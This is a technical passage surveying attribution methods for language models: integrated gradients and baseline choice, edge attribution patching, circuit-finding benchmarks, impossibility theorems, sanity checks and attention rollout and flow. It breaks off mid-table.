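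No numerical check catches the difference. Completeness holds in both cases, and the output at both baselines is 0, so both pass Sundararajan and colleagues' recommended test that the baseline output be near zero. They add that the baseline should also carry no signal. In their example, a slightly altered photograph of a microscope gets a score of zero for "elephant" from a classifier, but if it were used as the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. This rule excludes (1, 0), which contains a shoe. It is harder to apply to text, where it isn't clear which input would represent an absence of words.

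Sundararajan and colleagues defend the all-zero embedding as a baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero embedding represents the extreme case of an unimportant word. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in IG scores for a question-answering model and suspected that the zero baseline was the cause. This is weak evidence against the baseline, since a faithful attribution can look patternless to people, but the paper was right to call the choice of baseline an open issue.

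In models such as BERT, the mask token can serve as the baseline instead. These models are trained to fill in words that the mask has replaced, so it appears in their training inputs and stands for a missing word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) prefers it to the padding token, which fills up short texts to a fixed length, because the padding embedding is untrained and could lie close to some words by accident. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the two by measuring a model's output on sequences made up only of masks or only of padding. For 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding. For a single token, it was 1.36 with the mask and 1.40 with padding, so the mask was hardly more neutral at that length.

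*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four baselines for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT: zeros, masks, padding, and the mean of all the input embeddings. Each baseline keeps the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text, so that they score zero.

Pythia and other ordinary decoders are not trained on mask tokens, so using one as a baseline gives them a kind of input they weren't trained on. One solution is to train the model differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to restore masked text, partly so that masking a token produces the kind of input it was trained on. For an existing decoder, the best baseline is often a contrasting sentence of the same length. For example, the baseline for "The key to the cabinets" could be "The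 keys to the cabinets", which is normal English, but only "key" can then receive any credit because the other words are the same.

### The points between words

Even when the baseline and the input are both ordinary text, the points between them are not. Halfway from a zero baseline to the input, every embedding has half its usual length, and the vector halfway between the embeddings of "keys" and "key" is not the embedding of any word. IG averages gradients over these points, although the model was not trained to behave sensibly there.

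Layer normalisation, a rescaling step omitted from the earlier formulas for a transformer layer, adds to the problem with a zero baseline. It divides each vector by its own spread, so halving an embedding may barely change what the first layer receives. Much of the change in output can then fall close to the baseline, where a few evenly spaced points will miss it. Plotting the output along the line shows this and takes little computation.

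*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path that stays near real words. For each word, the method finds other words that lie between it and the baseline in the embedding space, and uses them as points on the path. It shifts these points slightly if necessary so that every coordinate moves in only one direction along the path.

This only reduces the problem. A vocabulary is finite, so any continuous path must still cross the gaps between words, and the shifted points are no longer exactly words. Each position also moves along its own chain of neighbours, so the words at one step rarely form a sentence. The points on the path are closer to real words, but the path is no longer straight, so the theorems that single out IG no longer apply. The scores also depend on the vocabulary and on the rule for choosing words from it.

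To score "key", sequential IG holds every other word at its real embedding and moves only "key" from the mask embedding to its own. It repeats this for every other word, so each word has its own baseline.

Each path in sequential IG changes only one word, so by completeness, the scores of that word's dimensions add up to the output on the real sentence minus the output with that word masked. Before any rescaling, and apart from integration error, each word's total is therefore the same as the score from ablating that word with a mask. For a sentence of n words, ablation computes these totals with n + 1 runs of the model, while sequential IG needs n times m gradient computations, where m is the number of integration steps per path.

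Sequential IG also shares ablation's weakness that the words' scores need not add up to the change in output. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* compared the method with others on film reviews by masking the top or bottom 20 per cent of words and measuring how much the prediction changed. That test suits a method that amounts to masking words, so a good result is weak evidence that the path itself is better.

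### From tokens to components and edges

IG requires only a function and two endpoints, and the endpoints can be activations, the vectors that a model computes between input and output. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025), for example, uses IG to estimate how setting a learned feature inside the model to zero would change a verb prediction.

Activation patching, which Yao and colleagues used in their experiments on verb agreement, directly measures the effect of an internal activation. The experimenter runs the model on a clean sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", but replaces one activation with its value from a corrupted sentence, such as "the keys to the cabinets". The resulting change in output is that activation's effect. Researchers use these effects to find a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour. They often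 patch edges, the connections from the output of one component to the input of another. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a model with about 120 million parameters, and researchers must patch each one in a separate run.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient. In the version for edges, called edge attribution patching (EAP), the score of the edge from component u to component v is

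(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted sentences, and L is the output of interest with its sign reversed. The gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

The formula extrapolates from the slope at the clean sentence to the corrupted one, so it fails when that slope is not typical of the path between them. An extreme case is when L is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predicted probability distribution is from its normal one. This divergence is zero when nothing is patched and cannot be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum. Every gradient there is zero, so EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

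Attention creates flat spots of its own. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with the same value, 1, and ignores a third with value 0. The head's output is 1. Lowering the attention score of either position, the number that goes into softmax, shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Only lowering both changes it. They show that the gradient with respect to the attention score aⱼ is

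∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where z is the model's output, s stands for the attention weights, and gₖ is the slope of z with respect to the weight on position k. If all the positions that get substantial weight contribute equally, the terms cancel and the gradient almost vanishes.

IG avoids this problem only if its path moves the two scores together. If all three attention scores start equal, the head's output is 2/3. Raising the first two together increases the output to 1, and IG attributes 1/6 to each. If the path moves only one of them while the other stays high, IG attributes about zero to the score that moves, as ablating it alone would.

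EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, keeps the difference in activations and replaces the single gradient with an average:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))/∂(input of v)

Here e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted sentences. The model runs on m blends of the two, and every edge uses the same m gradients. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough.

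EAP-IG averages gradients along a path through the input embeddings, but multiplies the average by a difference between activations. It is therefore not an exact path integral for the edge, and completeness isn't guaranteed. Suppose an activation is the square of one embedding number, and the output is the square of the activation. Moving the embedding number from 0 to 1 changes both the activation and the output by 1. The average slope of the output with respect to the activation is 2/3 along this path, so the EAP-IG score approaches 2/3 as the number of steps grows. Moving the activation itself in a straight line would give a score of 1. A variant of EAP-IG moves the activations, but the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

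Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 small. To test a circuit's faithfulness, they kept its edges, replaced the others with their corrupted values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On subject–verb agreement, with sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet", EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward block, which EAP-IG ranked highly. When the task was to name a capital city's country, EAP-IG's circuits were at least 0.2 more faithful at every size, on a scale where 1 is the full model.

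EAP and EAP-IG both did badly on indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads that Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over some milk, and has to name Mary as the recipient. With the logit difference as the output, their circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from activation patching soon passed 0.8. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true patching effects, higher than EAP's. But EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the true one. EAP-IG was better at ranking the top edges, which matter most for building a circuit.

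### The Pythia-70m comparison

A striking figure in favour of IG comes from McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. McCann predicted how much the loss would change after replacing a component's activation with its mean, and then made the replacement and measured the change. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured effects for a two-layer toy transformer that reads strings of brackets, trained five times, and for the final checkpoint of a Pythia model with about 70 million parameters:

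| Model | Components ablated | Attribution patching | IG with 32 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer, five training runs | 10 in each | −0.63 to 0.59 | Above 0.9995 |
| Pythia-70m | 6 layers | 0.05 | 0.98 |

Completeness forces the strong result in the IG column. McCann's IG path starts at the mean activation, the same value that the ablation puts in, and moves one component while the rest stay at their clean values. Write G(a) for the loss when that component's activation is a. The IG scores then add up to G(clean) − G(mean), and the ablation measures G(mean) − G(clean), which is the same number with the opposite sign. With enough points along the path, the two would agree perfectly apart from sign on any model, including an untrained one.

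So the 0.98 measures how well 32 points approximate an integral. It isn't evidence that IG is faithful in any sense beyond reproducing this one ablation. McCann acknowledges this, calling such agreement a check on the numerical machinery, but still recommends IG as the default way to predict the effects of patching in trained models. That advice makes little sense here, because ablating six layers takes six runs of the model, while predicting the results with IG takes 6 × 32 = 192 gradient computations. IG saves work only when many components share the same gradients, as in EAP-IG, and then the exact identity no longer holds.

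The result for attribution patching is more informative because the method isn't guaranteed to agree with ablation. The correlation of 0.05 is a rough estimate, since with six points its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.8. The size of the predictions is stronger evidence of disagreement, since they were roughly 10 to 100 times too small.

McCann's explanation is that gradients become small and noisy once training has converged. For the training loss, a more specific reason is that training could have moved a layer's output slightly towards its mean by adjusting the layer's output weights and biases. Near a minimum of the loss, such small adjustments barely change the average loss, so a first-order estimate of the ablation effect has to be close to zero, however important the layer is. This argument doesn't apply to a logit gap on selected sentences, because training did not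 minimise that gap. Attribution patching may therefore do much better in the usual search for circuits than a correlation of 0.05 suggests.

McCann also tested whether the IG scores of one toy model could predict ablation effects in four others, after searching for the best match between their components. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the models' outputs were nearly the same. Unlike the IG scores of input tokens, which depend only on the function a network computes, the scores of its components also depend on how training happened to distribute the computation among them.

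### How IG compares on recent benchmarks

The main benchmark for finding circuits comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*. It covers four kinds of task (IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with eight billion parameters. The faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

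where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted question, and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits of many sizes, starting with 0.1 per cent of the edges, and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average gap between f and 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f itself, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components favouring the wrong answer can prefer the right one more strongly than the full model does.

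They also trained a small model to use a known circuit and measured how well each method ranks that circuit's edges above the others. In the table, 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0.5 is chance. The last two columns are averages over eleven combinations of model and task. The CPR figures come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition that used the same benchmark.

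| Method | Ranking of known edges | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, path through input embeddings | 0.71 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG, path through activations | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.30 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG through the inputs performs best on average. Its advantage is large on CPR but tiny on CMD, where it comes from a single case, IOI on the model Qwen-2.5, in which the distance falls from 0.15 to 0.02. Without that case, EAP would be slightly ahead on CMD. Random circuits score about 0.72, so all three methods find much of what matters.

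Exact activation patching, which all three methods try to approximate, does not always score best. On IOI with Qwen-2.5 its CMD is 0.49, far worse than either version of EAP-IG. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. They also point out that it measures each edge separately, whereas a circuit test removes thousands of edges at once. Even perfect estimates of single-edge effects would not guarantee a faithful circuit, which limits what any amount of integration can achieve.

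The best entries in the competition built on EAP-IG. One team averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to remove. This raised the CPR for IOI on GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43, although the team submitted no results for the larger Gemma and Llama models. Another team noticed that some edges get positive EAP-IG scores on one sample of sentences and negative scores on another, so they resampled the data, discarded edges whose sign was unstable, and changed how they selected the rest. Their circuits had some of the lowest CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG through the inputs.

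EAP-IG remains a standard tool in 2026. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) both describe it as the remedy for flat gradients, but it no longer performs best. Edin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the benchmark's public test set with Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which changes the backward pass instead of averaging gradients over many points. GIM flattens the softmax when computing gradients through attention, so that positions with similar values no longer cancel each other. It also treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

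The halving corrects double counting that IG avoids without a correction. Edin and colleagues take a query of 4X and a key of 5X, whose product at X = 3 is 180. The gradient there is 120, and multiplying it by 3 gives 360, twice the product's actual change from X = 0. The average gradient along IG's path from 0 to 3 is 60, and multiplying that by 3 gives the correct 180. GIM needs only one gradient computation, while IG needs several.

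Edin and colleagues also tested GIM on input tokens, using seven language models with one to nine billion parameters and six datasets, including ones for fact-checking, sentiment and hate speech. GIM outperformed earlier gradient-based methods in tests that remove the top-ranked tokens or keep only those. These tests suit GIM well, because they remove many tokens at once and its treatment of attention is meant to imitate removing several things together. GIM is also not implementation-invariant, because its rules apply to particular operations in the network.

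## What the axioms do not guarantee

People often read a positive attribution as a prediction that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the model ignores the feature. The axioms support neither reading. Take three functions of a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | IG score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
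| A(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B(x) = 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C(x) = x − x² | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With only one input, completeness makes the IG score equal to the change in output from the baseline, so A and B both get 1. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises A to 1.1 and lowers B to 0.88. C gets a score of 0, although its output falls as steeply as B's at x = 1.

The IG score here correctly measures B's rise of 1 between the baseline and the input. It doesn't show how B behaves just beyond the input.

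### A theorem about guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every complete and linear method. These methods include IG and SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values and fills in missing features with values from other examples.

They treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The user sees only the attribution for one input, and has to choose between two hypotheses about what the model does when one feature varies within a small interval around its current value. The output might rise with the feature, for example, or it might fall. A test is any rule that turns the scores into a probability of choosing the second hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of choosing the first hypothesis when the first is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second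 when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, and always choosing the second hypothesis gives 0 and 1. With a complete and linear method, no test can beat this kind of guessing:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the interval the user asks about. The class of possible models must also be moderately rich, meaning that for any behaviour inside the interval, it includes models that behave that way there and continue outside it in two straight-line pieces. ReLU networks of a reasonable size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models don't, and for them the attribution gives the right answer.

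The proof extends the example of A and B. Let g be any behaviour inside the interval, s any score, and f a model that depends only on this one feature and equals g near the input x. By completeness and linearity, the feature's score is g(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. Since x′ lies outside the interval, we can set f(x′) to g(x) − s, which makes the score s. Doing this with the same s for a rising g and a falling g gives two models with the same attribution. If a test chooses "falling" with probability p given that attribution, its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

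Conversely, two models can behave identically around an input and still get different attribution scores because they differ at the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient does better on the most local version of the task. If the interval is small enough, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to the feature, while IG and SHAP still can't do better than guessing. IG integrates gradients all the way from the baseline to the input to get around saturation, which is also why its scores give so little information about the neighbourhood of the input.

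An IG score supports only one comparison, between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is "the keys to the cabinets", the score of "key" is the effect on the logit gap of replacing "keys" with "key". The score of "key" against an all-zero baseline doesn't determine how the gap would change if "keys" were used instead.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, and training might never produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to answer this objection by calculating averages and running experiments.

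The calculation uses functions of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. With a baseline of 0, the IG score is a − 1 and the slope at the input is na − 1. Their signs differ when a lies between 1/n and 1, which happens 15 per cent of the time for n = 2 and approaches 34 per cent as n grows.

Bilodeau and colleagues say that for a family of other baselines, the signs differ 25 to 50 per cent of the time. This range is correct if the baseline values average zero, but they leave out that condition. Their statement therefore allows a single baseline value of 0.8 with n = 2, for which the signs differ only 2 per cent of the time. How often a score misleads about direction thus depends a lot on how far the baseline is from the input.

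The experiments used ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, to test whether the attribution could predict if raising the feature increased the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. A single pixel usually has very little influence on an image classifier, so the image tests may have been nearly impossible to pass. None of the datasets contained text, so how often IG misleads people about language models remains open.

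Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly, which can take many runs. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing ten features by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. Assuming the output can't change faster than the inputs do, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

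For short texts, testing a change directly often takes less computation than IG. To find out whether the number of "key" controls the verb, a researcher can run the model on "the keys to the cabinets", which takes one forward pass. Attribution is more useful when there are too many possible changes to try, because the researcher can use it to choose which ones to try first.

### When equally good models disagree

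Training can produce many models that are equally accurate but rely on different features. This is especially likely when features are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that one can nearly replace another. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do.
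- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

The scores here measure a feature's overall importance to a model, such as its average absolute SHAP value across a dataset, not its contribution to a single output.

The theorem's only premise is the Rashomon property, which requires that, for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and some other model scores the second higher. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for every model. But one of the two models scores the features in the opposite order, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

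The proof depends almost entirely on the premise. It uses neither correlation nor equal accuracy, although both help to explain why the premise is often true and why it matters. Caraker and colleagues give one argument for the premise, based on a symmetry that real features rarely have. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping them inside a model gives a second model with the same expected loss and the two features' scores exchanged.

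"Faithful" also has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the field. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the attribution scores, even if those scores don't reflect what the model relies on. The theorem would therefore hold even for a perfect attribution method, since two models that use different features should have different rankings.

Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Lean verified that the central theorem follows from the Rashomon property alone, but it can't establish that a given set of trained models has this property. For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues make the result conditional on training producing a dominant feature in each correlated group. They argue only informally that training almost never gives two features exactly equal scores.

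The paper's numerical predictions for boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees, depend on further axioms. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it, but the paper's measurements show that this is only roughly true.

The disagreement can be large. In a dataset of breast tumour measurements, two features have a correlation of 0.98. When Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models with different random seeds and data splits, the order of these two features flipped 48 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. In a set of 20 neural networks, 87 per cent of all feature pairs flipped more than 10 per cent of the time. Recomputing SHAP on one fixed network produced that much flipping in only 11 per cent of pairs, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks. Correlated features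 don't always flip, however. In a dataset of loans, three correlated pairs stayed stable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

Their solution is to average the scores over many training runs and report ties where the order remains unclear. This gives a stable description of what the training procedure tends to produce. But it doesn't describe any particular model, so it does little to help someone who wants to know why the model they are studying wrote "are".

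The paper wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. IG has both properties. Their theorem is about what a user can infer from one model's scores, while the paper's own theorem is about whether a single ranking can suit several models.

### Disagreement in transformers

Caraker and colleagues did not extend their theorem to transformers, but they ran a small test on DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, scoring each token by the attention it received. Across ten copies of the model with random noise added to the attention parameters, 88 per cent of neighbouring token pairs changed order in more than 10 per cent of cases. Across five models fine-tuned from different seeds, the figure was 14.5 per cent, even though a pair passes the 10 per cent threshold if its order differs in just one of the five. The average rank correlation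 between the fine-tuned models was 0.96. The noisy copies are therefore a poor guide to what separate training runs would produce. Caraker and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence on IG in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They trained pairs of classifiers on four text datasets, using BERT and three related models. The two classifiers in each pair started from the same pretrained transformer and differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top. The two gave the same answer on the vast majority of texts.

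For texts on which both classifiers agreed, Zafar and colleagues took the quarter of tokens with the highest scores from each and divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. For IG, the average was 56 per cent. If two lists are the same length, this means they share about 72 per cent of their tokens, compared with 25 per cent for lists chosen at random. So the classifiers agreed on most of the important tokens, but a user who looked at only one classifier could easily have been misled about the rest.

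IG can't violate implementation invariance here, because the two classifiers don't compute the same function. Zafar and colleagues present this as a test of that axiom, but the classifiers only gave the same labels to most real texts. Their confidence could differ, and so could their outputs along IG's path from the baseline.

### Randomising the parameters

Another way to test an attribution method is to damage the model and see whether the scores change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the parameters of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attributions before and after. In a second test, they compared attributions from a normal network with those from one trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation's scores hardly changed when the researchers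 randomised the parameters, so they judged the method unsuitable for debugging a model.

IG's result in the randomisation test depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. The outline of a bird was still visible in IG's map after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

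The outline survives because IG multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, and that difference doesn't depend on the model. For a linear model w · x with a black baseline, the score of pixel i is wᵢxᵢ. (The 2018 paper gives half this value, which would violate completeness.) Randomizing w leaves the score of every black pixel at zero, and bright pixels still tend to have large scores.

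Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of IG, had already made this point in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier version of the work. They noted that nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical handwritten-digit image are black, so those pixels score zero under any network. Without them, the correlation between absolute scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives about the same correlation.

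Later researchers questioned the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise does extremely well because the test gives a high score to any map that differs from the original. They also found that guided backpropagation predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image better than IG did, even though it does badly on the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's outcome depends on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too.

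Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful attribution might change little when the top layers are randomised. The lower layers stay intact, and if they do not respond to part of an image, the layers above cannot use it. In networks with residual connections, information also flows around a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. Transformers also have residual connections, so this objection applies to them too.

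Sarpong and Commey say that passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient for an attribution to count as an explanation. Passing may not even be necessary if the randomised model still behaves much like the original.

### What the checks show on text

The first results for text looked good for IG. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised a BERT sentiment classifier from the top down. The median cosine similarity between the token scores before and after randomisation was close to zero. They explain that embeddings have no equivalent of a black background, and that positive and negative values cancel when IG adds up the dimensions of each token.

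However, a median near zero is weaker evidence than it seems. The random weights in the final layer are as likely to be positive as negative, and reversing the sign of all of them reverses the sign of every IG score. The similarity is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative, so its median would be near zero even if the pattern of scores stayed the same except for an overall reversal of sign. The spread of the similarities would be more informative. The signed correlations for images have the same problem.

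Zafar and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared trained classifiers with ones whose top layers were random. For IG, the highest-scoring tokens overlapped by 50 per cent, not far below the 56 per cent between two trained classifiers. For SHAP, the figures were 29 and 65 per cent. But they left the pretrained transformer intact, so some overlap is to be expected. They also measured each token's IG score by the length of its vector, which discards the sign.

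They also count it as a failure that attributions for the untrained classifiers beat random rankings when they removed the top tokens. A faithful method should do that, since even an untrained network depends on some tokens more than others. But the result does show that a good score on a removal test is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

The choice of similarity measure can also change whether an explanation method appears to pass a parameter randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the parameters of a transformer for medical images. IG changed more than any other method tested, with a cosine similarity of 0.63 between its maps before and after. By this measure the model's built-in explanation appeared to fail clearly, with a similarity of 0.96, but its top tenth of image patches before and after overlapped by only 11 per cent, about what chance would give. Smooth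 maps with no negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that are meant to be interpretable. It used Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and a language model judged how well short descriptions of the features matched the text that activated them. Features from randomised models scored about as well as features from trained ones. The paper didn't test IG, but its result is a reason not to treat an explanation as correct just because it makes sense to a reader.

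*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes routinely comparing findings about a trained model with what the same method finds in a suitable control. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. In the paper's example, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from the activations of a BERT model with random parameters. A finding about a trained model should therefore count only to the extent that it exceeds the control result.

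The paper suggests partly trained checkpoints as a control, as well as random parameters. For verb agreement, these checkpoints would be a much more demanding control than random parameters. Around step 512, the smaller Pythia models match the verb to the nearest noun, so they have already learned a good deal about singular and plural words. If "key" got the same score at that checkpoint as at the end of training, the score would be poor evidence that the final model had learned to find the subject.

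## Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention weights are the easiest scores to get from a transformer, because the model computes them anyway. In the first layer they are also easy to interpret. A weight of 0.56 on "key" refers to the word "key", since the vector at that position is still the word's embedding. By the last layer of an encoder, the vector at that position also contains information from other words, so a high weight on it doesn't show which word mattered.

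In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to the vectors inside BERT. A word's share of the vector at its own position fell from layer to layer, although it usually remained the largest share. Diagrams that draw attention as links between words therefore become less accurate in higher layers.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer network to predict verb number and found that its attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They suggest that the vectors there may all carry similar information. Attention rollout and attention flow are their two methods for tracing attention from an upper layer back to the input.

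### The attention graph

Both methods use a graph with one node per position at every level of the network, from the token embeddings to the output of the last layer. For "the key to the cabinets" in a six-layer encoder, that makes 5 × 7 = 35 nodes. Edges connect each node to all five nodes one level down. Each edge's weight is the attention weight averaged over the heads in that layer.

These weights leave out the residual connection. To include it, Abnar and Zuidema write a layer as V + WV = (W + I)V, where the rows of V are the vectors, W is the averaged attention matrix and I is the identity matrix. Each row of W + I sums to 2, so they divide by 2:

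A = 0.5W + 0.5I

At least half of each node's content then comes from the node directly below it. The formula leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward block.

Rollout treats the weights in A as proportions. If a node takes 40 per cent of its content from a node below, which takes 90 per cent of its own from some token, that path contributes 36 per cent. The weight of a path is the product of its edges, and a token's score is the sum over all paths that lead to it. Multiplying the matrices of all L layers does this for every token at once:

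Rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Each row of the result contains one top-layer position's scores for the input tokens, and the scores in a row sum to 1.

Attention flow treats the same weights as edge capacities. The researcher picks a top-layer node as the source and one input token as the sink, and an algorithm finds the largest flow between them. No edge can carry more than its weight, and each node in between must pass on exactly what it receives. A single path can carry no more than the smallest weight along it, but adding up these minima over all paths can overstate the total, because paths in a deep network share edges.

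### Two tokens, two layers

Take two tokens and two layers with these attention matrices:

W₁ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.2, 0.8]]

W₂ = [[0.2, 0.8], [0.5, 0.5]]

Adding the residual connection gives:

A₁ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.1, 0.9]]

A₂ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.25, 0.75]]

Four paths lead down from the first top-layer position:

| Path | Edge weights | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through position 1 to token 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
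| Through position 2 to token 1 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Through position 1 to token 2 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Through position 2 to token 2 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.4 |

This position's raw attention in the top layer is (0.2, 0.8). Adding the products for each token gives rollout scores of (0.52, 0.48). The two paths to each token share no edge here, so adding the minima gives the maximum flows, (0.7, 0.6).

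The flows sum to 1.3, although the edges leaving the top position have a total capacity of only 1, because each flow is computed separately with the full capacity of the network. Flow scores are therefore not shares of a total. Sending flow to both tokens at once would keep the total at 1, but it could be divided between them in more than one way, which is a problem for the claim that attention flows are Shapley values.

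Rollout scores sum to 1 whether the logit gap is 5 or 0.1, so they do not satisfy completeness in the sense that IG does. Neither rollout nor attention flow can give "cabinets" a negative score for favouring the wrong verb, because no attention weight is negative.

Abnar and Zuidema give a running time of O(dn²) for rollout and O(d²n⁴) for flow, for d layers and n tokens. Doubling the length of a text therefore makes rollout take 4 times as long and flow 16 times as long. The figure for rollout applies to a single top-layer position, and multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes n times as long. In theory, newer maximum-flow algorithms need time almost proportional to the number of edges.

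The difference in running time hardly matters on short texts. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) timed several methods on a ten-word sentence. Rollout took 0.15 seconds, flow 2.3 seconds and IG 2.7 seconds. Unlike the original, their version of flow computes one flow for all the tokens together and adds a term that makes the solution unique.

### How much weight the residual connection gets

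Raw attention in the example favours the second token, while rollout slightly favours the first. Tracing the attention back through the first layer doesn't cause this reversal. Multiplying W₂ by W₁ without the residual correction gives (0.28, 0.72), which still favours the second token. The correction itself changes the order. Write λ for the weight on attention, so that A = λW + (1 − λ)I:

| λ | Rollout | Flow |
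|---|---|---|
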